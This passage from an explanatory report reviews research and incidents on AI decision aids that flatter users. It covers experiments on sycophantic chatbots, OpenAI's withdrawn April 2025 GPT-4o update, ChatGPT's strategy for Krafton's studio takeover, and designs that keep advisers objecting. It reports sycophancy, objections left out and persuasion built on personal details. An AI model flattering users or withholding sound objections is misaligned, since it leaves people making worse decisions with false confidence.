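| Gap between the choices of people with opposite leanings | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Change in the size of errors, on tasks with a right answer | – | −0.12 | −0.04 to −0.10 |
| Change in certainty that the choice was right | – | +0.12 to +0.16 | +0.17 to +0.20 |

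The ordinary chatbot lowered the choices of people who leaned towards more by 0.11 standard deviations and raised the choices of people who leaned towards less by 0.10, so the gap between the two groups shrank by about 0.22. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap shrank by only 0.03, which is indistinguishable from no change.

The chatbot moved people away from the side they leaned towards, even though it gave about eight arguments for that side for every five against. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people have usually thought of the arguments for their own side already, so one new argument against it may count for more than several familiar ones in favour. The smaller errors on tasks with a right answer fit this explanation. The researchers found no sign that the extra time to think explained the result.

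The chatbot's choice of arguments predicted its effect better than its flattery did. Across tasks and chatbots, the gap was about 0.11 standard deviations wider for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of supporting arguments. That share was 15 points higher for the more sycophantic chatbot than for the ordinary one, which predicts a difference of about 0.17, close to the observed 0.18. A decision aid probably does more harm by leaving out objections than by praising the user.

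The 0.22 figure may overstate the convergence. Three of the tasks allowed only two answers, such as whether to vote, and people's choices in such tasks can move closer together simply because some people answer more randomly. When the researchers used participants' certainty about the answer instead of their choices for these three tasks, the overall effect fell to about 0.14, still well beyond chance. Convergence is also not always an improvement. If Ada and Ben each moved halfway towards the other's choice, Ada would give up some of a good launch.

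The estimate showed convergence in 25 of the 30 individual tasks and was significant at the 10% level in ten of them, where chance alone would produce one or two. Only one task, deciding how much to pay for two bags of coffee, showed a significant effect in the opposite direction at that level, which is about what chance would produce.

With ordinary instructions, the newer GPT-5.2 narrowed the gap between choices at least as much as GPT-4o did. When an extra line told the models to build the user's confidence, GPT-4o still narrowed the gap somewhat (by about 0.1), but GPT-5.2 no longer did. A newer model may therefore give better advice by default and also do more to please users when its developer asks it to.

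Few experts expected these results. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. Of these, 85% correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic, but 82% also predicted that such a chatbot would move choices further apart. Only six predicted both that it would bring choices closer together and that extra sycophancy would counteract this effect.

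### Choosing how much to invest

In the portfolio task, participants divided $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund for one year. In one of the two conversations printed in the paper, the participant was leaning towards savings. The ordinary chatbot asked how a 15% fall would feel. The participant said it would be upsetting, and the chatbot suggested keeping 80% in savings. The participant put $200 in the fund.

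In the other conversation, the participant was leaning towards the fund. The more sycophantic chatbot had not asked about risk, but replied that the participant seemed willing to accept some. It later mentioned an even split as a possibility, and the participant put $650 in the fund. This chatbot may have mistaken the participant's optimism about the market for a willingness to take risks.

Two conversations are too few to show how the chatbots usually behaved. Across the five financial tasks, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.15 standard deviations, about the same as across all 30 tasks on the more cautious measure. This estimate is uncertain because it comes from only five tasks.

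### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the conflict comes from the choice of comparison group. Conlon and Schwardmann included a group without a chatbot. Compared with that group, people who used the more sycophantic of their two chatbots missed out on the benefit of better advice, but on average their choices were about as extreme. Cheng and colleagues compared only two chatbots. Had Conlon and Schwardmann done the same, they would have found that the more sycophantic one left people's choices 0.18 standard deviations further apart, and might have concluded that sycophancy polarises decisions.

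The studies also measured different things. Cheng and colleagues asked how people felt about a past action and what they intended to do, while Conlon and Schwardmann mainly studied choices. But Conlon and Schwardmann also asked participants how confident they were in the direction they leaned. On this measure, the more sycophantic chatbot did push people apart, by 0.12 standard deviations compared with no chatbot, and the ordinary one did not.

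So agreement can raise confidence without changing the choice, much as the hand-picked calorie estimates raised confidence without improving accuracy. The added confidence could still affect later decisions. A manager who is too sure of a launch may not ask the finance department about it, or may keep funding it after bad news.

The kind of decision probably matters too. A chatbot asked about a quarrel has only one person's account and little independent information to add. Cheng and colleagues found that the approving replies were less likely to consider the other person's perspective. In many of the 30 tasks, by contrast, a chatbot could supply a fact or a calculation. When one participant was deciding how much to put into a shared fund, the ordinary chatbot calculated that they would get back only 40 cents for each dollar they contributed.

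People also have more of their self-image at stake in a quarrel than in a tax calculation. Conlon and Schwardmann included moral tasks, and the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap less in these (0.07) than in the others (0.16), though the difference could easily be due to chance. None of the moral tasks involved admitting to having treated someone badly.

Political opinions also involve people's identity. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje and colleagues, 2025) covers four highly polarised issues. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, standard models did not affect people's attitudes, but models set to agree or disagree more explicitly sometimes did. The title's claim about extremity therefore seems to apply to chatbots that agree unusually readily, not to the ones most people use.

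A decision about a product launch resembles both studies in some ways. An aid can give Ben failure rates and market data he lacks. But he may have spent a year on the product, and the aid may have only his side of an argument with a sceptical colleague.

Neither study tested an aid that had learned about its user over time. The economists' chatbots usually started with one fact about the participant, the leaning in the opening message. The chatbots in the live chats about quarrels followed a fixed instruction to approve or condemn. In most tests of language models, a user profile increased agreement, so an aid with a profile may behave more like the economists' sycophantic chatbot than their ordinary one. If so, its users might become more confident and lose most of the benefit of advice, but still choose no worse than they would alone. This is a guess, because the sycophantic chatbot was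 given only one extra line of instruction, which is a poor substitute for years of notes about a person.

### Whether people prefer agreement

If users prefer agreeable chatbots, developers have a commercial reason to supply them. In the live chats about real conflicts, people who received answers approving of their behaviour rated them about 9% higher than people who received disapproving answers. They also trusted the chatbot's competence 8% more and its integrity 9% more, and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the market is unlikely to correct sycophancy without outside pressure.

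Conlon and Schwardmann found no demand for extra agreement. On five-point scales, participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful than the ordinary one and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose the same chatbot for a later task, a choice that counted for some of them. These differences are tiny. The model mattered more to participants, who were about 5 percentage points more likely to want GPT-5.2 again than GPT-4o.

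Hall and Hart (2026) had 438 participants each discuss a relationship problem of their own with one of three chatbots, in an experiment that Lee (2026) describes in the Korean blog post *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*. One chatbot validated the participant's view, one challenged it, and one was a popular model with no special instructions. Participants liked the validating chatbot more than the challenging one, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot wrote longer, more developed replies and felt they had learned more. The model with no special instructions had effects close to those of the validating chatbot.

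The three studies are fairly consistent with each other. People dislike a chatbot that opposes them, but they do not seem to want more agreement than ordinary chatbots already give. Developers may therefore have little reason to make chatbots more agreeable, and some reason to avoid making them much less agreeable.

The evidence that opposition makes people think is weaker. People may have written longer replies because they were thinking more deeply or because they were defending themselves. As Lee points out, the experiment did not measure whether anyone made a better decision, and it covered only one conversation on one kind of problem. None of these experiments included a chatbot that objected only when it had good grounds.

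What people want may also depend on the question. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants were more likely to ask for a chatbot's help with complex tasks and tasks that had a right answer, and less likely to with moral ones. This is encouraging, because information is most useful on questions with a right answer. But people also take personal decisions to chatbots. Lee cites a South Korean government survey of 1,019 recent users of generative AI, of whom 44% had used it for counselling or mental health. Of those, 18% (about 80 people) said they had followed its advice on a major decision, such as leaving a job or a partner. The survey did not establish whether the AI changed their minds or confirmed what they already wanted to do.

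### Personal details as a means of persuasion

A user profile can also make an aid more persuasive when the aid disagrees with the user. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) tested this in *Annie, Are You Okay?* with 240 Americans who had invested in the stock market. Participants ranked three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments, using real market data with the names removed. They then discussed the companies with GPT-5.4 and ranked them again.

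The researchers decided in advance which ranking the chatbot would argue for. They used all six possible orders equally often and gave the chatbot the same evidence whichever order it defended. No order was clearly correct, so the chatbot's ranking had no more merit than the participant's. By chance, the chatbot argued for a different ranking from the participant's own with 205 of the 240 participants.

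The researchers varied two kinds of personalisation separately, so a quarter of the participants got both and a quarter got neither. For half the participants, the chatbot matched its style to their personality, for example by being more exclamatory with extraverts. For half, it used a profile of their circumstances and values to frame its arguments, and each reply had to connect a point about the stocks to a fact about the person, such as their job, age, income or household.

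Using personal circumstances clearly increased the share of participants who changed their ranking, from 35% to 59%. Rahman and colleagues measured the distance between two rankings by adding up how many places each stock would have to shift to turn one into the other. Participants closed about 56% of the average distance between their own ranking and the chatbot's when the chatbot used personal details, and about 37% when it did not. Matching the chatbot's style had no reliable effect.

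Participants also rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to invest in each company. These ratings moved about 27 points towards the chatbot's ranking with or without the personal details. The details may therefore have changed how people ranked similar options more than their willingness to invest in them. The investments were also hypothetical.

People who got the personalised arguments noticed the tailoring and said the chatbot had influenced them more. But they did not rate it as more trustworthy, intelligent or correct than the other participants did. Those who had disagreed most with the chatbot at the start thought its advice less sound, yet they moved furthest towards it, partly because they had more room to move.

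Other experiments that Rahman and colleagues cite also find that people's opinion of an adviser is a poor guide to its effect. Takayanagi and colleagues (2025) had people rank real stocks after talking to an AI financial adviser, and scored their rankings against an expert ranking. Participants placed more emotional trust in the adviser personality that gave worse advice. Eder and colleagues found that people rated a model that shared their opinion as the most persuasive, although it changed their opinions least and a model that disagreed with them changed their opinions most.

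It is less certain that personal details usually make AI more persuasive. In some studies that Rahman and colleagues review, political messages tailored to individuals worked no better than general ones. In larger studies of conversations, a model's training and instructions mattered more than information about the person, and relevant facts were central to persuasion. Stock rankings may be unusually easy to influence, because the options were similar and someone's age or income can be a good reason to prefer one investment to another.

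Tailored arguments can also correct mistakes. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which conversations tailored to each person reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted two months. An aid could use Ben's profile in the same way to make him take the 20% risk seriously. The stock experiment suggests that the same technique could persuade him to accept a plan with no particular merit.

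## Two documented incidents: the GPT-4o update and the Krafton takeover plan

In two incidents from 2025, an AI adviser seems to have failed as a check, though neither is a documented case of an adviser that learned one user's preferences and then stopped objecting. In one, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users, then withdrew it within days. In the other, the chief executive of a South Korean games company used ChatGPT to plan how to take control of a studio and avoid a large payment.

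### What changed in GPT-4o

OpenAI released the update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. A few days later it published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in which it blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. On 2 May it published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes a model that flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

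OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score answers on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

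This can happen even if nobody means to reward flattery. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 8 points and an agreeable one 7, while users' thumbs give them 5 and 9. If the thumbs count for 10% of the total, the candid answer wins by 7.7 to 7.2. If they count for 30%, the agreeable answer wins by 7.6 to 7.1, although the main signal has not changed. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI did not give the real weights.)

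OpenAI was less sure about the role of memory, the stored information about users. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory broadly increased sycophancy. It gave no figures for either statement.

### Why OpenAI released it anyway

The GPT-4o update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said, after talking to the model, that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the good test results than to this vague unease and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

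OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But a New York Times investigation, which Khaleej Times ran as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. According to The Decoder's summary of the investigation, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, management approved the release to prioritise engagement, because users in the A/B test had come back more often.

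On either account, the A/B test was a poor safeguard because it measured what users liked, and people tend to rate approving answers more highly. The testers were a better check here because their objections did not depend on the model's popularity.

OpenAI watched the new version for two days and concluded by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder adds that the restored version also had problems with sycophancy, so the rollback undid only the latest increase.

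OpenAI then promised to treat faults in a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early and announce even subtle updates.

Later models did better on OpenAI's own measurements. OpenAI's *GPT-5*, the safety report for the next major model, lists reduced sycophancy among its main advances. *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes the figures. On a fixed set of messages resembling real ones, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early trials with real users, sycophancy became 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying ones. These figures compare one model with another and do not show whether either becomes more agreeable as it learns about a particular user.

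### One model for everyone

For the GPT-4o update, OpenAI used pooled feedback from many people to adjust a single model to users in general, then gave that model to everyone. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. Ada and Ben would both have got a more flattering adviser, even if neither had ever rated a response.

A fault that reaches everyone at once is relatively easy to notice. Users could compare answers, complain in public and remember how ChatGPT had behaved the week before. If Ben's aid gradually learned to spare him bad news, Ada's would behave as usual, and Ben would have nothing to compare his with. His aid's fault would also be harder to reverse, because OpenAI could restore an earlier model for everyone without removing a note in Ben's profile that he dislikes pessimism.

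The GPT-4o incident therefore supports the claim that training an AI on users' approval can make it a weaker adviser, and that a careful company can miss the problem. It provides little evidence about personalisation and none about whether anyone made a worse decision, which OpenAI did not report measuring.

One of OpenAI's first remedies was more personalisation. It planned to let users choose between several default personalities and steer ChatGPT with real-time feedback, as far as this was "safe and feasible". These options could help users who dislike flattery, but they could also let users who dislike objections get fewer of them.

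### The Krafton takeover plan

Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the American studio behind the underwater survival game *Subnautica*, in October 2021. It paid $500 million and promised an earnout of up to $250 million more if the studio's revenue was high enough. The dispute over the earnout went to Delaware's Court of Chancery, where the judge, Vice Chancellor Will, set out the facts in detail in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc.* (2026).

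Krafton owed $3.12 for every dollar of revenue above $69.8 million, up to a maximum of $250 million, which it would owe once revenue reached about $150 million. The contract also left the studio's founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and its head, Ted Gill, in control of the business, including the timing of launches. Krafton could dismiss them only for causes such as intentional dishonesty.

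In May 2025, Krafton's finance team forecast that releasing *Subnautica 2* in August would trigger a $191.8 million earnout. Krafton valued the whole studio at about $93.5 million. Its chief executive, Changhan Kim, had led the purchase and feared looking like a "pushover". He began to consider ways to avoid paying the earnout, including dismissing the three executives.

Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, advised against this on 2 June. She told Kim that the company would probably still owe the earnout if it dismissed them with cause, and that it might face a lawsuit and damage to its reputation. Kim then consulted ChatGPT and got much the same answer. He complained to Park that ChatGPT now "starts to answer" that cancelling the earnout would be difficult. This wording may mean that earlier answers had been more encouraging, but nobody can check because Kim deleted the conversation.

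ChatGPT's later replies were more useful to him. At its suggestion, Kim set up a task force, Project X, to negotiate a deal on the earnout or else carry out a "Take Over" of the studio. He then asked how Krafton should proceed if there was no deal. ChatGPT produced a "Response Strategy", which Kim passed to Richard Yoon, his head of strategy. Its summary recommended that Krafton:

- tell the public repeatedly that quality and fans' trust came first, so that the dispute would not look like a large corporation against a small studio
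- use legal and technical means to lock down publishing rights and access to the game's code
- freeze the earnout, but leave room to negotiate
- prepare legal memorandums, log all communications and seek outside advice
- offer key staff incentives to stay, and line up replacements in case they left
- combine hard and soft tactics, so that moderates in the studio could push for a compromise.

Krafton followed most of this over the next month. It sent the founders a legal letter demanding that they return to their old roles. It posted a message to fans on the studio's websites, falsely stating that the founders were considering an invitation to lead the game again. It also locked the studio out of its account on Steam, the online shop where the game would go on sale. When negotiations stalled, Yoon told Kim that it might be easier "to just do a takeover", and Kim replied, "Set a date." On 1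 July, Krafton dismissed all three executives.

In March 2026, Will ruled that Krafton had breached the contract. She found that the three had not been intentionally dishonest and that Krafton had looked for a pretext. She reinstated Gill, ordered Krafton to restore his access to Steam and extended the earnout deadline by 258 days. She left damages for a second phase.

The two sides settled on 1 July 2026, before that phase reached a ruling. Engadget's *Messy Subnautica 2 saga ends with Unknown Worlds CEO departing again* (2026) reports that the game came out in May and sold over 4 million copies, enough to trigger the payout. Krafton agreed to pay bonuses to all the studio's staff. Gill, who stepped down again, said the team would get "significantly more" than under the original deal. 문 (2026), in *크래프톤, '서브노티카' 언노운월즈 전 경영진과 합의*, reports that Krafton's official disclosure gave no terms.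 Park had been right about the lawsuit, and Krafton also ended up paying bonuses.

### Whether ChatGPT gave in

Retelling the case as a story about a sycophantic chatbot leaves out ChatGPT's first known reply, which supported Park. Engelland (2026) does this in *AI as executive advisor*, writing that Kim did not want Park's answer and so "found an AI that gave him the one he wanted". Engelland also writes that Kim bypassed his lawyers, but Krafton's legal department helped carry out the plan. Engelland writes that the court called for "independent human judgment", but that phrase does not appear in the opinion. Will's ruling rests on the contract, which Krafton would have breached just as clearly if Kim had thought of the plan himself.

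ChatGPT's first reply dealt with whether Krafton could cancel the earnout, and its second, the strategy, dealt with what Krafton could do if the studio refused a deal. ChatGPT could therefore write the strategy without abandoning its first answer. A good adviser would have repeated that answer alongside the strategy and warned that seizing control could itself breach the contract. The summary that Will quotes contains no such warning, though the full strategy may contain one. The summary also does not recommend dismissing anyone, an idea Kim had before he consulted ChatGPT.

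The opinion quotes none of Kim's prompts, so how he got from one answer to the other is unknown. He might have argued with ChatGPT, left out the contract's terms or just asked for a plan. He testified that he used it to get faster answers, "just like Google search", and made dozens of queries a day, according to PC Gamer's *After Krafton denied its CEO consulted with ChatGPT on the Subnautica 2 mess*. He had deleted the conversation about the "no-deal" scenario, although others from the same period survived. He said he deleted it because OpenAI might use confidential company information for training.

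There is also no evidence that ChatGPT had learned what Kim liked to hear. The opinion mentions no memory or user profile. Kim already had Park's objection in writing before he asked ChatGPT for a strategy. The case is better evidence that a decision-maker can hear a sound objection and go ahead anyway.

### Getting agreement from an adviser that has not changed

Even if an adviser learns nothing about its user, the user can defeat the check by asking other advisers until one approves. Suppose a chatbot approves 90% of good launches and 10% of bad ones, and half of all launches are good. If Ben asks once and gets approval, the launch has a 90% chance of being good. Now suppose he asks up to seven such chatbots, stopping at the first approval. If their answers are independent, a bad launch will get approved 52% of the time (1 − 0.9⁷), and a good launch almost always will. A launch approved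 this way has only a 66% chance of being good.

Every chatbot in this example is as good a check as before, and the problem is how Ben uses them. With real chatbots, it is harder to escape an objection by asking a second one, because they share many of their errors and the second will tend to raise the same objection as the first.

Ben can also stay with one chatbot and change the question. If he asks whether to launch, it may tell him that the risk of failure is 20% and advise against it. If he then asks for a launch plan in a new conversation, it may write one without mentioning the risk. A memory of the first conversation could make the chatbot a better check, because it could repeat the warning. The memory systems that Bensal and colleagues tested would be unreliable for this, because their notes tended to keep the user's claim and drop the assistant's reply.

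With an aid that adapts, by contrast, Ben gets fewer objections even when he asks the same question in the same way. The two problems can also make each other worse. If Ben keeps rewording his questions until he gets approval, and the aid records which answers he accepts, his attempts become training data. Eventually the aid may approve the first time he asks, and he will not know that there was an objection.

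### What the logs would have to contain

To show that a learned profile caused an adviser's silence, investigators would need more than a transcript. They would need:

- every prompt and reply in order, including those in deleted conversations
- the exact profile, memory notes and standing instructions that the model received with each prompt, since a copy of the profile from a later date may differ
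- the model version and settings
- the history of the profile, showing which conversations or clicks produced each note
- any warnings that the system generated but did not display.

Investigators could then rerun the same prompts many times with and without the profile, since a chatbot's answers vary. Suppose it fails to raise a sound objection in 80 of 100 runs with the profile and in 20 of 100 without it. At least 60 of the 80 failures are then due to the profile, so there is at least a 75% chance that the profile caused the failure in the original conversation. A third set of runs, with a stranger's profile of the same length, would show whether the profile's content mattered or just the extra text. To show that the failure did harm, investigators would also need evidence that the user would have heeded the objection.

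OpenAI would be well placed to run such a test on its own models, but nobody could now run it on Kim's deleted conversations unless copies survive. Lawsuits may reveal more logs. The law firm Sidley warns in *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* that executives' prompts may not be legally privileged and can become evidence in court. Executives therefore have a reason not to keep records that investigators could obtain.

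## Trials of designs that keep an adviser disagreeing

It is hard to prove afterwards that an aid held back an objection, so several research teams have tried to build aids that reliably raise objections. Most of the aids they tested had little information about the individual user. The trials can therefore show whether a design produces useful disagreement, but not whether the disagreement would continue after years of personalisation.

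### Giving someone the job of objecting

A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against a plan, whatever they privately think. Charles Schwenk, a management researcher, combined the experiments on this technique in a 1990 meta-analysis. People who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who did not, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003). Valacich and Schwenk later wrote in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that the technique works better than relying on experts without any built-in conflict, and so does dialectical inquiry, in which someone argues for a rival plan as well as against the first one. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared the two methods in 25 groups working on a planning task in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*. The groups with a devil's advocate based their plans on better assumptions but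 took longer.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubts that role-play can replace a person who really disagrees. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes her comparison of a sincere dissenter and a devil's advocate who made identical arguments. The sincere dissenter got people to think more widely, while the devil's advocate mostly got them to think of more reasons for their original view. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says you can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

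Schwenk compared a devil's advocate with no opposition, and Nemeth compared one with a sincere dissenter, so both findings can be right. Software could resemble either kind of opponent. A chatbot instructed to oppose every plan is like a devil's advocate, and will object to Ben's launch whatever he says about it. If it objects because it estimates a 20% chance of failure, it is more like a sincere dissenter, since better evidence about the launch would change its answer.

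Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested the role-playing kind in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate*. They asked 350 people, in 120 groups of two or three, to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each group saw the prediction of an AI model that was right 66% of the time overall. It was right only 48% of the time for Black defendants with few earlier offences, because the researchers had deliberately left such cases out of its training data.

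In most groups, a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 then acted as devil's advocate. It opposed either the AI model's prediction or the majority's view, and it either asked three questions at the start or joined in throughout the discussion.

Of the four versions, only the one that opposed the AI model and joined in throughout made groups significantly more accurate than groups with no devil's advocate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, or at most about 7 percentage points, and the evidence for it is thin (P = .047), especially since four versions were compared. Opposing the majority, the version most like an aid that challenges its user, had no detectable effect on accuracy.

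The most accurate groups also rated their own performance and teamwork lowest. A company that surveyed users to choose between these designs could easily have rejected the best one.

AI can also raise objections for people who are afraid to. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 96 people in groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". In one version, an AI questioned the emerging consensus after every eight messages, which improved the atmosphere and people's satisfaction. In another, the junior could also send objections privately to the AI, which reworded them and posted them as its own. Juniors then took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied. The study mainly measured how people experienced the discussion, so it does not show whether the groups made better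 decisions.

### A chatbot that corrects financial mistakes

The largest effect comes from a financial adviser that MIT researchers built to challenge its users. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, Ross, So and Lo (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with ten statements about money on a scale from −100 to 100. All ten were common misconceptions, though participants did not know this. A chatbot based on GPT-4o then argued against the one each participant believed most strongly, using explanations from finance professors.

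In the second of three experiments, with 721 people, the researchers compared this chatbot with three alternatives.

| What participants did | Average fall in belief, compared with the unrelated task | Share whose belief grew stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Did an unrelated task | – | 10.8% |
| Wrote down their reasons for the belief | No significant change | About 20% |
| Discussed the belief with a chatbot that had no instruction to correct it | No significant change | 27.6% |
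| Talked to the chatbot that had an instruction to correct it | 49 points | About the same as for the unrelated task |

In the first experiment, the correction was still detectable ten days later. Zaino reports in *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI* that Eric So, one of the researchers, partly blames sycophancy for the weakness of off-the-shelf chatbots. Another cause may be that GPT-4o could not reliably recognize the misconceptions as false. When Ross and colleagues repeatedly asked it to rate the statements, it agreed on average with several of the misconceptions.

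The comparison probably overstates the effect of the instruction. The correcting chatbot's users also had a longer discussion, since only that chatbot held a conversation of several messages. The researchers excluded 24% of its users, compared with 1–5% of the other groups, because only these users had to send enough messages on the topic to be included. Some of those excluded may have been resisting the argument. But even if the chatbot had no effect on any of them, the average fall would be about 37 points.

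A more serious limitation is that the researchers knew in advance which beliefs were wrong. This method needs a reliable list of errors, as did the instruction that improved ChatGPT's portfolios by listing common investing mistakes. In the "Annie" experiment with stock rankings, a persuasive chatbot also moved people towards a view with no particular merit. Ross and colleagues measured what people said they believed, not how they invested.

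The third experiment varied how advanced the chatbot's arguments were. Arguments at the participant's own level of financial knowledge reduced the belief by 54 points, while arguments well below that level reduced it by only about 26. Arguments above that level worked about as well as matched ones. This kind of personalisation is useful because the chatbot adapts its explanation of an objection to the person but raises the objection with everyone.

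### Who sees whose opinion first

An AI adviser may be less likely to echo its user if it gives its opinion before it sees theirs. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested both orders with 70 American doctors, who diagnosed written cases based on real patients. Some doctors consulted a customised GPT-4 from the start. Others first worked out their own answers, then pasted them into the chatbot along with the case.

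The doctors who answered first scored 75% before they saw the AI's opinion and 82% afterwards. Those who used the AI from the start scored 85%, which was not significantly different from 82%. The AI alone averaged 87%.

The chatbot had instructions to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers. To test this, the researchers took 29 cases from each group and checked how often all three of a doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list. This happened in 48% of cases when the AI had seen the doctor's answers and in 3% when it had not. The sample is small, and the researchers thought of this check only after reading the transcripts, but the gap is very large.

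The chatbot still helped doctors who had answered first. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. But part of its apparent second opinion repeated the doctor's own.

Software can prevent this more reliably than an instruction. It can send the model only the case, save the answer, and then send the doctor's view for comparison. If the aid has a memory, the first request should also leave out the user's profile and past conversations, since these may reveal which answer the user favours. Everett and colleagues did not test this arrangement.

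Making the user answer first is meant instead to protect the user's judgment from the AI's mistakes. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's opinion immediately, and eight saw it only after recording their own.

When the AI marked a finding as present, 71% of the first group's answers agreed with it, compared with 65% of the second group's. On findings where experts tend to agree, the radiologists who had answered first did slightly better when the AI was wrong (66% correct against 62%) and slightly worse when it was right (94% against 96%). With so few radiologists, these differences are uncertain.

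Radiologists who recorded an answer before seeing the AI's changed only 70 of 10,560 answers. They changed about 5% of those where they and the AI disagreed, although the AI was more accurate overall (94% against 90%). They also found the AI less useful, but took no longer over the task. If Ben writes down 5% before he sees the aid's 20%, he may become more attached to his own figure.

Answering first is one example of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept a recommendation. Other versions make them ask for the advice or wait for it. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that such designs reduced overreliance on AI more than explanations did. But people trusted and liked the designs less, and most of the benefit went to those who enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026)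 notes that the designs that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome.

These designs help people who agree too readily with an AI. They could make matters worse if the AI tends to agree with its user, because the user enters an answer first and the AI can then go along with it. It would be better to record Ben's estimate, hide it from the AI until the AI has made its own, and then show him both.

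An aid could also show an unpersonalised answer beside the personalised one. None of these trials tested that, but it would help users see what a personalised answer omits, which the tested designs do not. In the PRISK tests, models left out many more useful options when they had a profile and memories. With both answers on the screen, Ben could notice that only one mentions a 20% risk.

With two answers, though, Ben would have twice as much to read, and he might simply choose the one he prefers. The software could save him time by showing the second answer only when its facts, probabilities or warnings differ from those in the first. It would also have to rewrite leading questions, because a prompt like "explain why we should launch" reveals Ben's opinion even without his profile.

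### Interrupting only for serious problems

AI Consult checks the work of clinicians at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya. Most Penda patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. GPT-4o looks for mistakes in the background as clinicians type their notes. A green tick means it found no problem. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red message marks a serious concern, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing but need not follow it.

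The colour depends on what the clinician has written about the patient, not on how that clinician has treated earlier warnings. Cole and Diaz, the doctors who respond so differently to alerts, would therefore both get the red message. Penda did adjust the system for its clinicians as a group. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that early versions showed too many red messages about incomplete patient histories, so the team made the rule more lenient to avoid alert fatigue.

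Korom and colleagues compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. The reduction in treatment errors was only 4% before Penda began encouraging clinicians to respond to the warnings. Even after the encouragement began, the clinicians who left the most red warnings unresolved got worse again towards the end.

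This study was not randomised, and most of its authors worked for Penda or OpenAI. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) later reported a randomised trial that assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate slightly favoured the AI, but it was compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the AI to one more.

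The trial could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a halving of the failure rate. Experts judged the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's notes to be better. Michigan Public (2026) quotes a clinician who says the tool helped her catch a child's illness that she would ordinarily have missed. Such cases could matter a great deal to a few families without changing the overall failure rate much. The researchers estimate that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

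An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 of the red warnings. It rated 92% of them safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the warnings, partly followed 57.3% and did not follow 23.2%. The panel considered their response unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

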